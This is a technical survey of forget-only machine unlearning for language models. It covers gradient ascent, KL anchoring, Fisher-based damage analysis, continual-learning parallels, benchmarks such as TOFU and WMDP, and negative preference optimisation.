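# Removing knowledge from a model without retain data while preserving its general capability

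## What is missing when only the forget set is available

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that particular data or knowledge no longer affects its behaviour, without training a new model from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. For large language models, copyright disputes over training text have added to the demand, as have worries that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

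Unlearning normally starts with two sets of examples. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. The unlearning procedure uses the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities. In forget-only unlearning, also called retain-free unlearning, the retain set is unavailable.

### The usual objective and its second half

Most methods fine-tune the model, which means that they continue its training for a short time on a small amount of data. Training works by making a number called the loss as small as possible. In unlearning that number is usually a sum, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, write in this form:

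$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

θ denotes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

The simplest forget loss comes from gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of its training text, and gradient ascent reverses this procedure on the forget set to lower those probabilities. For a prompt x and an answer y, the forget loss is the average of log p(y | x) over the forget set, so minimizing it makes the answers less likely.

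For the retain loss there are two common choices. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and the pairing of this with gradient ascent goes by the name Gradient Difference. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions p and q over the next word t it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

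The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. In unlearning, p and q are the model's output distributions before and after the change, so a KL retain loss penalises any drift in its outputs on the retain examples.

More recent methods mostly replace the forget loss but keep this structure. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) describes representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) as pushing the model's activations at one layer towards random vectors on forget-set text, while holding them at their original values on retain-set text. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* by Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), uses the model as its own classifier. It compares the words the model would predict after a prefix such as "as a novice in bioweapons" with those after "as an expert in bioweapons",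 and trains a small add-on to the weights that shifts the model's predictions towards the novice's. Both methods need a retain set. Gandikota and colleagues added theirs because concepts in a language model are entangled, and changing one can disturb related ones.

Without the retain set, only the forget loss is left. Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, in *RKLU* (2026), trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics, then used gradient ascent to remove one topic. Accuracy on that topic fell to zero, as intended, but accuracy on the others also fell, from 70.81% to 25.50%. A model retrained without the removed topic scored 70.96% on the others, so gradient ascent caused the drop, not the absence of the data.

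### Two goals under one name

What the retain set should contain depends on the purpose of unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out two goals.

The older goal is to match a model that never saw certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it formally. Let D be the training set, F the forget set inside it, and R = D \ F the retain set, which contains all the remaining training data. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so training on R yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow this distribution. It is approximate if the two distributions are within some tolerance τ of each other, under a distance the researcher must specify.

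The other goal is to suppress a capability, whatever data it came from. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making weapons rarely knows which documents the model learned the relevant facts from, and may not care. McKinney and colleagues express this goal with the same two terms, a forget term and a KL term, but here the retain set is a sample of the uses the developer wants to protect, and it need not equal D \ F.

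Yoon and colleagues argue that only the retraining goal should be called unlearning, because suppression depends on a policy choice, such as whether "forget bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Most of the literature uses the word for both goals. Ren and colleagues instead distinguish between methods that try to remove knowledge from the weights and methods that only keep it out of the outputs. They classify gradient ascent as a removal method and RMU as a suppression method, but note growing evidence that many removal methods only suppress knowledge in practice.

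The choice of goal changes what counts as collateral damage, meaning a loss of ability on material that nobody meant to remove. Suppose a company trained a model on mathematical reasoning traces that it had no right to use, an example from Yoon and colleagues. Under the retraining goal, the model should lose any mathematical skill that a model retrained without the traces would lack. Under the suppression goal, the natural comparison is with the original model, and any drop in ability outside the target is damage.

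A missing retain set may matter less for suppression than for retraining. For retraining, the retain set R is a definite body of data, and anything else is a substitute for it. Suppression has no single correct retain set, so well-chosen public text may work about as well as the original corpus, and the difficulty becomes choosing that text.

The benchmarks differ in the same way. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then have it forget some of them while others serve as the retain set. Since the model learned about the authors only in fine-tuning, producing a reference model takes little compute, because researchers need only repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set. MUSE applies a similar design to news articles and books. It scores models on six criteria,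 including verbatim memorisation, remaining knowledge and privacy leakage, and it also includes a retrained reference model.

Such a reference is much harder to get for knowledge from pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model reads most of its text. *FIT to Forget* (2026) handles this by constructing synthetic forget and retain data, then fine-tuning one model on both and another on the retain data alone. The evidence on whether unlearning matches retraining therefore comes mostly from facts that researchers put into the model themselves. Unlearning could work differently on knowledge that a model learned from many scattered documents.

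The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests suppression. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote its questions about material that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component in dangerous knowledge, so that they could publish them without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. The final version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and the paper also introduced RMU. A good result is a low score on these questions with general ability intact. The Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark (RWKU), by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), tests whether a model can forget 200 famous people. It has 13,131 probes for the forgotten facts and 11,379 for neighbouring facts that should survive, but no retrained model to compare with.

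Researchers in this area often use two general tests to check what a model has retained. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history and computer science, and *KUDA* (2026) is one of many studies that use it to measure retained general knowledge. TruthfulQA tests whether a model's answers are true, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses both its free-form and multiple-choice versions.

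On these benchmarks, having a retain set does not guarantee that a method will remove the knowledge or preserve general capability. Gandikota and colleagues compared RMU and ELM on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the score from 64.4% to 30.5% and lowered MMLU by one point. On Llama 3 8B, RMU cut the biology score only from 71.2% to 49.4%, while MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. ELM did better on that model, scoring 33.3% on the biology questions and 57.2% on MMLU.

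The form of the retain loss matters too. In *GUARD*, Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on the books half of MUSE, where the original model scored 66.9 on knowledge it was supposed to keep. That score fell to zero with gradient ascent alone, to 11.4 with ordinary training on the retain set added, and to 36.2 with a KL term added instead. The KL term's advantage may come partly from weaker forgetting, because that model still scored 22.3 on the knowledge it was supposed to lose, down from 59.4, while the other two scored zero.

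### Why the retain set may be missing

The most obvious reason for lacking retain data is that the person doing the unlearning did not train the model. Anyone can download an open-weight language model, but Jin and colleagues point out that the pre-training corpora of most such models are inaccessible. A hospital or software firm that adapts one has only the weights and perhaps a description of the training data.

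In other cases the retain data has been deleted or can't be accessed. Niu and colleagues mention corpora that an organisation has deleted to comply with the law. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lists storage, privacy and access constraints. Kumar and colleagues treat reliance on retain data as itself a privacy risk, since the procedure has to keep handling personal records that nobody asked to delete.

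A third difficulty would remain even if every file were available, because a general-purpose model should keep more than anyone can list. A retain set small enough to train on is a tiny sample of this, and Jin and colleagues warn that any deviation from the distribution of the original corpus can affect the model's performance. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) add in *SHRED* that an ideal retain set is often unavailable, and that one practitioners design by hand biases the model towards its own subject matter. In practice, the retain set is often whatever general text is available. The WMDP benchmark uses WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to represent everything a language model knows outside weapons and hacking.

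The forget set can also be incomplete. A model may have learned a single fact from many documents, and Jin and colleagues consider it very hard to find them all. Their benchmark, RWKU, therefore gives researchers only the original model and the target's name.

### Four degrees of access

"No retain set" covers several different situations. What a method can do depends on what else is available, so it helps to order these situations by how much is available, starting with the least.

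With only the weights and the forget set, gradient ascent can still be used, but it causes the damage described above. Newer methods use the forget set itself to protect the model's other capabilities. SHRED, by Hu and colleagues, separates the words in each forget-set text that carry specific information, such as names and dates, from the ordinary language around them. It lowers the probability of the specific words and trains the model to leave its other predictions unchanged. RKLU, by Kumar and colleagues, is for classifiers and spreads the probability of the forgotten class evenly over the remaining ones. In the newsgroup experiment, it kept accuracy on the other topics at 69.83%, so at least a small classifier with a fixed list of answers can avoid the collapse seen under gradient ascent without retain data.

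The text a language model generates reflects what it learned, so it can substitute for missing data. Jin and colleagues use this approach when the forget set is missing. They have the original model write passages about the target person, then apply ordinary unlearning methods using those passages. The model can also generate substitutes for retain data. This requires no outside material, only computing time and some confidence that the samples cover what matters.

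An outside model can write substitute retain data. Niu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 more authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, to replace TOFU's retain data. They also had it generate news articles and fantasy fiction to replace MUSE's. The total cost was about $40. This approach requires slightly more than the original model's weights, because whoever writes the prompt must know the topic and format of the missing data.

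Proxy data is public or generated text that takes the place of the missing retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* combines text close in subject to the forget set, such as harmless academic writing when the target is hazardous biology, with WikiText for general knowledge. Choosing the nearby text requires some judgement about where the target ends. For TOFU, the nearby text concerns other fictional authors, which is what the true retain set contains, so results there may overstate how well the approach works when nobody knows what the original data looked like.

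Someone who has the training data can store a summary of it for later use. *DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers. Before any deletion request arrives, it fits a probability distribution to the internal vectors that the model produces for each class, and stores only the distribution's parameters. When a request comes, it draws artificial vectors from the distributions of the classes that should stay and trains on them. A person who downloads a finished model cannot compute this summary, and depends on the publisher to have released one. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this dependence by estimating, after training, the Hessian of the unseen remaining data, a matrix that describes how the loss on that data curves as the weights change.

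The labels that papers use don't reliably show how much data a method needs. The SHRED and DISCERN papers both call their methods retain-free, but SHRED needs only the weights and the forget set, while DISCERN needs a pass over the full training data before the first request. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues explicitly allow dataset statistics in their definition of retain-free, and they separate methods that compute such statistics beforehand from those that do not. The term "zero-shot" is also used inconsistently. Kumar and colleagues use it for unlearning without a retain set, and Jin and colleagues use it for unlearning without either the retain set or the forget set.

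Substitute data can also replace less of the retain set than it seems to. Niu and colleagues use GPT-4 text only to decide how much weight to give each forget example. On the news half of MUSE, this raised the retained-knowledge score of negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, from 37.2 to 46.5, close to the 50.0 achieved with real retain data. But the underlying method still trained on the real retain set throughout. As Niu and colleagues note, the procedure avoids original retain data entirely only when the base method has no retain term, as with gradient ascent. The 46.5 is therefore evidence that synthetic text can guide the weighting of examples, but it doesn't show how well the method would work without any retain data.

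### The same problem in continual learning

Forget-only unlearning is closely related to the older problem of continual learning, which is how to train a model on new tasks in turn without losing what it learned before. The central obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns something new tends to lose earlier abilities quickly and drastically. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) stress that the same network can learn both tasks if training mixes their examples, so lack of capacity is not the cause. The retain term in unlearning does this kind of mixing. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues make the parallel explicit by treating the original training as one task and each deletion as another.

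Of the six approaches to continual learning that van de Ven and colleagues review, three work by adding a term to the loss, and so carry over most directly:

- Replay mixes examples that represent the earlier data into the new training. The examples can be stored originals or the output of a generative model.
- Parameter regularisation penalises changes to the weights, usually in proportion to how important each weight was for earlier tasks. Many methods estimate that importance with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output distribution reacts to a change in each weight.
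- Functional regularisation penalises changes to the model's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, the anchor points. It needs no correct answers for them, since the original model supplies its own.

All three approaches usually use the earlier data, whether for replayed examples, importance estimates or anchor points. Learning without forgetting, a well-known continual learning method, avoids this by using the new task's inputs as anchor points. Van de Ven and colleagues report that this tends to work well when old and new inputs have similar structure, though nothing guarantees that the new inputs suit the old tasks. In forget-only unlearning, the new inputs are the forget set, the only inputs on which the model's outputs are supposed to change.

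## How removing one thing damages another, and what continual learning predicts

A language model uses many of the same weights to answer questions on different subjects, so an update that lowers the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Continual learning theory offers a way to estimate how much they change, at least for small updates.

### Damage in a linear model

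In a linear model the damage can be worked out exactly. The model multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the prediction x·θ. Suppose somebody wants to remove a training example with features x_f, on which the model's error is e. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error adds ηe·x_f to the weights, where η is the step size. The prediction for any other input x_q therefore changes by

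$$\eta \, e \, (x_q \cdot x_f)$$

The product in brackets is large when the two inputs have similar features, and zero when their feature vectors are at right angles. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) extends this analysis to many steps of ascent and compares the result with a model retrained without the example. The damage to a retained example still depends on its alignment with the deleted one.

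A neural network behaves almost like a linear model when its weights change only slightly. The features are then the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to each weight. Two texts are neighbours in this sense if the network's outputs on them depend on the same weights in the same way. Texts on the same subject will often be neighbours, but texts on different subjects can be too.

### The cost of a small update

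Let d be the change in the weights. A natural measure of damage is the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the change, averaged over inputs x from the data to be kept. For small d, we can expand this average in powers of d.

At d = 0 the two distributions are the same and the divergence is zero. The first-order term is

$$-\,d \cdot \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; -\,d \cdot \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; 0$$

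because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are. Another way to see this is that the KL divergence is never negative, so d = 0 must be a minimum, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. What remains is the second-order term:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+d}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\right]$$

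G is the Fisher information matrix on the retained data. For a language model's next-word predictions, it equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, the approximation on which McKinney and colleagues build their unlearning method. Computing G requires the retained inputs but not their correct answers, because y comes from the model's own predictions.

In the formula, damage depends on an update's direction as well as its size. A small change to the weights alters the model's outputs considerably in directions where G is large, while even a large change has little effect where G is close to zero. In a fixed direction, damage grows with the square of the distance, so the first small amount of forgetting does little damage and each further amount adds more.

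Unlike KL, the retain loss usually has a first-order term, so even a tiny step can raise it in proportion to the step's size. KL has no such term because it measures change of any kind, and therefore counts an improved answer as damage too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* that the retain loss's first-order term is zero for every retained example only if the update is at right angles to all of those examples' gradients. Their method removes the part of each forgetting step that fails this condition, so it needs a batch of retain data to compute the gradients.

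Finding the least damaging step is now a problem in algebra. Let g be the forget gradient, the direction in which forgetting increases fastest, so that a small step d gains g·d of forgetting. Among all steps that gain an amount γ, the one with the lowest value of ½d′Gd is

$$d^* = \gamma\, \frac{G^{-1} g}{g^\top G^{-1} g}, \qquad \text{with damage} \quad \frac{\gamma^2}{2\, g^\top G^{-1} g}$$

This is the Gauss–Newton step that McKinney and colleagues use, up to a scaling factor. Multiplying by the inverse of G shrinks the update in directions where the retained outputs are sensitive and enlarges it where they are not.

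### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights. The retained outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, so G = diag(100, 1), but forgetting depends equally on both, so g = (1, 1). Each of the two steps below produces one unit of forgetting.

| Step | Change in the weights | Length | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the plain gradient | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 12.6 |
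| Along the inverse of G times the gradient | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.5 |

For the plain step, the damage is ½(100 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25), or about 12.6, and nearly all of it comes from the first weight. The corrected step barely changes that weight and achieves the forgetting mostly by changing the second. It moves the weights further in total but does about 1/25 of the damage. A penalty based only on distance from the original weights would be smaller for the plain step.

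In a real model, G is often close to singular, meaning that some directions appear to have almost no effect on the retained outputs. Its inverse is then very large in those directions, which makes the step unstable. McKinney and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal before inverting. This is called damping, and it acts as an extra penalty on distance from the original weights. In the example, adding 1 to each diagonal entry raises the damage only from 0.495 to 0.500. With a very large constant, the corrected step becomes the plain one.

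### Where the approximation should fail

The quadratic formula is reliable only close to the original weights. McKinney and colleagues note that it becomes more accurate as the step gets smaller, and they offer no guarantee for neural networks. An unlearning run usually takes many steps, and G changes as the weights move, so a direction that was harmless at the start may cause damage later in the run.

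Gradient ascent makes this worse because it lowers log p, which can keep falling forever, where p is the probability the model gives to the word being forgotten. The derivative of log p with respect to the model's raw score for that word is 1 − p, which is near zero when the model has memorised the word and near one when it has already forgotten it. So ascent pushes gently at first and hardest after the word has been forgotten. In the two-weight example, forgetting by ten units instead of one would multiply the predicted damage by 100, to about 1,260 for the plain step and 50 for the corrected one. Forgetting losses with a lower bound are meant to prevent this.

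Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculate the outcome of pure gradient ascent in linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is strong enough for the weights to settle, their final values depend only on the forget set and the penalty, so nothing the model learned from the retain data survives. If the penalty is too weak, the weights grow without limit. In practice people stop the run early, and the model's remaining ability depends on when they stop.

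G can also come from the wrong data. Suppose somebody measures G = diag(100, 1) on one collection of text, but the true matrix on the text that users care about is diag(1, 100). The "corrected" step now does 49 units of damage, about four times as much as the plain step. This is a serious worry for forget-only unlearning, which lacks the data that should define G. McKinney and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence. Their method generally changed outputs less than earlier methods did, even on instruction-following data that they had not used to compute G.

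Finally, some knowledge may be impossible to remove without doing damage. If the forget gradient in the example were (1, 0), all of the forgetting would have to come from the sensitive weight. The least damaging step would then be the same as the plain one, and would do 50 units of damage. A better optimiser can't help here, because the damage comes from the overlap between the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses but keep virology may face a similar problem.

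### Does change on the training data predict forgetting?

The formula needs data that represents the abilities to be kept. If the damage could be predicted from the training data alone, someone doing forget-only unlearning could monitor it without a retain set.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets during ordinary fine-tuning depends on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. They use this to explain why models forget less under reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on answers from elsewhere.

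The cleanest evidence comes from a small network that Shenfeld and colleagues trained on two tasks together, telling even digits from odd ones and recognising items of clothing, and then fine-tuned on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could solve the digit task in many ways. Across hundreds of runs, a quadratic fit to the KL on the digit task predicted forgetting of the clothing task with an R² of 0.96. In language models with three billion parameters, fine-tuned on mathematics, science questions and tool use, the R² was 0.71.

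They also tested the idea by intervention on the digit task, where they could calculate which correct labels lay closest in KL to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that the choice of target matters more than the training algorithm, though the labels can be calculated this way only in a toy problem.

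Shenfeld and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved, weighted by Fisher information computed on the old task. This is close to the quadratic account's d′Gd with G measured on the right data, so it should have predicted forgetting well. Its R² was only 0.58, better than the 0.34 for unweighted distance (the sum of absolute changes) but far below the R² for KL on the new task. The result counts against using the formula for complete fine-tuning runs, but it is less informative about small steps, since these runs moved the weights a long way. If the weighting used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, as is common, it also ignored interactions between weights.

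Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain the relationship between KL on the new task and damage to the old one. For a small weight update d, KL on the new task is ½d′Gd with G measured on the new task, and the damage is the same expression with G measured on the old task. This local account suggests that the two will rise together if both tasks are sensitive to the same directions in the weights. That is plausible for a small network trained on both tasks at once, but there is no general reason to expect it for a large model and an arbitrary pair of tasks.

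In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to training on answers that the model generates as it learns. An explicit KL penalty made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting in most settings, so it was not the cause. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because their language models stayed close to the original under reinforcement learning without such a penalty.

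Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, checked the relationship in a setting closer to everyday use. They fine-tuned language models on documents, either 5,000 invented news passages or about 3,200 biomedical texts, using several training methods. For each model and document set, they then correlated KL on the training text with the loss of ability in two areas:

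| Model | Training text | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news passages, higher KL divergence was correlated with more forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. On the biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative. But Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that each correlation is based on six runs. None of the eight exceeds about 0.81 in size, the threshold for significance at the 5% level with six points. The biomedical texts also generally caused less forgetting, which left less variation for any predictor to explain. These results cast doubt on a universal law relating KL to forgetting, but they don't show that KL is useless as a guide.

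KL on the training data is harder to interpret in unlearning than in fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, a model can often learn a task while changing its outputs only slightly, so a small KL is compatible with success. In unlearning, the training data is the forget set, where the outputs have to change, so a large KL may indicate either heavy damage or thorough forgetting. Preferring a small KL could still help to choose between updates that forget equally well, by favoring the one that changes the model's other predictions on the forget set least. SHRED follows a similar principle by changing only the words that carry specific information.

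### How far damage spreads in unlearning

Experiments on unlearning itself broadly support the idea that removing knowledge does more damage to knowledge that overlaps with it. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten subject areas, and removed each set from two language models. It measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text lower probability. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, average perplexity was 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages from the same subject area and 2.42 times on passages from other areas.

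The ordering was the same for both models and for two gentler methods, negative preference optimisation and training the model towards its own predictions with the target words made less likely. These two methods raised perplexity on the forget set by a factor of 1.05 to 1.65, so they did less damage partly because they caused much less forgetting.

The damage to unrelated subjects is large. On a logarithmic scale, perplexity rose about half as much on passages from other subject areas as on the forget set. Question answering was damaged less than perplexity suggests. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions written from the passages fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forget set, 3.6 for the same subject area and 2.9 for other areas. A model can give the true text much less probability than before and still rank the right answer above the wrong ones.

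Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. They described each pair of forget and evaluation sets with 80 features of the texts, without using gradients from the model, and trained standard regression methods to estimate the damage relative to the forgetting achieved. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best method explained 82% of the variation when tested on subject areas left out of its training, and the different methods explained between 57% and 71% on a tenth area held back until the end. Features that compared the two sets, such as their distance in meaning and the ratio of their lengths, predicted best. These features may work because similar texts rely on the same weights, but Su and colleagues did not compute G, so their result doesn't test the quadratic formula.

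An earlier paper, *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024), compared removing two kinds of data from a model trained to translate between English and German. The researchers added random strings of ten letters and digits, as well as extra ordinary sentence pairs, to the training data. They then applied gradient ascent to 512 of these examples at a time, with no retain set. Removing the random strings took more steps but barely affected translation quality. Removing the ordinary sentences quickly made translations worse, although a model that had never seen those sentences translated as well as the original model did before removal.

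This fits the local account. A random string has little in common with real sentences, so the model can forget it by changing the weights in directions that translation hardly uses. An ordinary sentence relies on the same weights as many others. Baluta and colleagues found that the model had also partly forgotten training sentences similar to the removed ones, but similar sentences from outside the training data were hardly affected. Similarity of content isn't enough to predict the damage, and memorisation seems to matter too. An evaluation that uses only text from outside the training data could miss this loss.

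Zhao and colleagues come closer to a direct test of the theory, although they measure the distance from a retrained model and not from the original one. They consider methods that combine gradient ascent with training on the retain set. For linear regression with n training examples, they show that the resulting error on any set of inputs X_a is exactly

$$\frac{\rho}{n}\, K_{af} \left(I - \frac{\rho}{n} K_{ff}\right)^{-1} e_f, \qquad K_{af} = X_a H_r^{-1} X_f^\top$$

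Here ρ is the strength of the ascent, e_f is the retrained model's error on the forget set, and H_r describes the curvature of the loss on the retain data. K_af is the product of features from the linear example above, corrected by the inverse of the curvature, and measures how strongly a change on the forget set carries over to X_a. K_ff measures how distinctive the forget examples are after accounting for the retain data, and the factor that contains it can greatly magnify the error if ρ is too large. Pure gradient ascent lacks the curvature correction, which leaves only the product of features, as with the plain step in the two-weight example.

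Zhao and colleagues checked the formulas on small image classifiers and tested whether the leverage measures, their name for the K matrices, could warn of damage in advance on language models. They also showed why methods that forget equally can do unequal damage. On a digit classifier, they matched several methods on forget-set loss and found that their outputs were very different from each other and all far from the retrained model's. However, computing the leverage in advance requires the curvature of the original training loss. Someone with only the weights and the forget set would have to get that curvature from the publisher or estimate it from other text.

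A more decisive experiment would compute ½d′Gd for a language model during unlearning and compare it with the KL measured on several kinds of retained text. Neither Su and colleagues nor Baluta and colleagues did this. The evidence that damage spreads where there is overlap is therefore stronger than the evidence that the formula predicts its exact size.

### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

If overlap causes the damage, the amount of damage should depend on how the model acquired the knowledge. Facts added in a short round of fine-tuning may be fairly separate from the model's other knowledge, while facts from pre-training have had far longer to become entangled with it.

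Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested this on two models that take both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on invented people and landmarks, then used negative preference optimisation, with identical settings, to remove either that knowledge or the pretrained knowledge of real faces and landmarks. The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. The same order held on average across eight unlearning methods, but the gap was smaller because some methods removed almost nothing and others left the model unusable.

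This experiment measures how fast the target knowledge disappears, not how much else is lost with it. Chew and colleagues make the link to damage with a mathematical argument. They point out that fine-tuned knowledge can always be removed from a model without damaging the abilities it had before, by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning. But this doesn't show that an unlearning method will find those weights, and restoring them would also erase anything useful learned in the same round of fine-tuning. In TOFU, that would include what the model learned about the authors it should remember.

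For pretrained knowledge they derive a minimum cost. Let γ be the amount by which the model's score on the target has to fall. The argument rests on three assumptions about the region around the original weights:

- The target score changes by at most K for each unit of distance that the weights move.
- At the original weights, the score on retained knowledge can improve at a rate of at most ε₀ per unit of distance, because training has already brought it close to its best.
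- Moving a distance r in any direction lowers the retained score by at least μr²/2, compared with what its slope at the starting point would suggest.

Because of the limit K, the weights must move at least γ/K to forget the target. Moving a distance r costs at least μr²/2 − ε₀r in retained score. Together these give

$$\text{retention cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu \gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0 \gamma}{K}$$

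which is positive as long as ε₀ is smaller than μγ/2K.

When ε₀ is zero, this bound has the same form as the minimum damage in the quadratic account, γ²/(2g′G⁻¹g), with the curvature in every direction replaced by its lowest value, μ. In the two-weight example, μ is 1 and K² is 2, so the bound would be 0.25, about half the true minimum of 0.495.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about μ is strong. It requires that changing the weights in any direction harms retained knowledge, which is roughly what the argument was supposed to establish. It is also hard to reconcile with McKinney and colleagues' observation that G is often close to singular. If some directions have almost no curvature, μ is almost zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem shows that damage would be unavoidable if every direction were entangled, but whether real models are that entangled has to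 be tested experimentally.

Benchmark results from Chew and colleagues suggest heavy entanglement, at least under simple methods. They used gradient ascent without a retain set, with the best settings they could find, to try to remove pretrained knowledge of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. On Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures fell by 21 percentage points for the items to be forgotten and by 22 for the items to be kept, so gradient ascent was not selective in this test.

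Padmanabhan and colleagues found a related pattern in fine-tuning, where models lost the most in the abilities they had gained from post-training, the later stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and solve problems. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on the news passages lowered its mathematics score from 49.9 to 24.5 and its instruction-following score from 80.7 to 65.8. Its score on a broad reasoning test, which post-training had improved only slightly, fell from 53.7 to 52.3. Across tasks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth.

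Both studies indicate that models most easily lose what they learned last. Results on TOFU may therefore make selective removal look easier than it is for knowledge from pre-training, because TOFU's invented facts are learned after pre-training. An update aimed at pretrained knowledge could also remove recently trained behaviour before the targeted knowledge. Refusals of harmful requests may be among the first behaviours lost, because models typically learn them in post-training.

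## Bounded forgetting losses and anchoring to the original model

Someone who has only a model and a forget set can still choose a forget loss that stops changing the model once the knowledge is gone. They can also add a penalty, called an anchor, that limits how far the model drifts from the original.

### Negative preference optimisation

The loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replace it with a loss that does have one:

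$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here p₀ is the original model, the average runs over the forget set, and β is a positive constant. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected answers. The loss approaches zero as the answer's probability does, and it cannot go below zero.

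The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, r and W are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the model forgets. Because r compares the probabilities of whole answers, it can fall very quickly. If each word of a 20-word answer becomes ten times less likely, r falls to 10⁻²⁰, and with β = 0.1 the weight is about 0.02. As β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

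Zhang and colleagues prove how fast logistic regression, a simple classifier, drifts when the forget examples have little in common with each other. The model's scores on the forget inputs move in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but in proportion to its logarithm under NPO, so doubling the length of a long NPO run adds only a small constant. The theorem covers only the forget inputs, though an update that moves their scores less usually moves scores on overlapping inputs less too.

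W is also a single number for each answer, so it shrinks that answer's gradient without changing its direction. In the two-weight example of the previous section, NPO would follow the plain gradient and slow down earlier, but it would not take the corrected step that did 1/25 of the damage.

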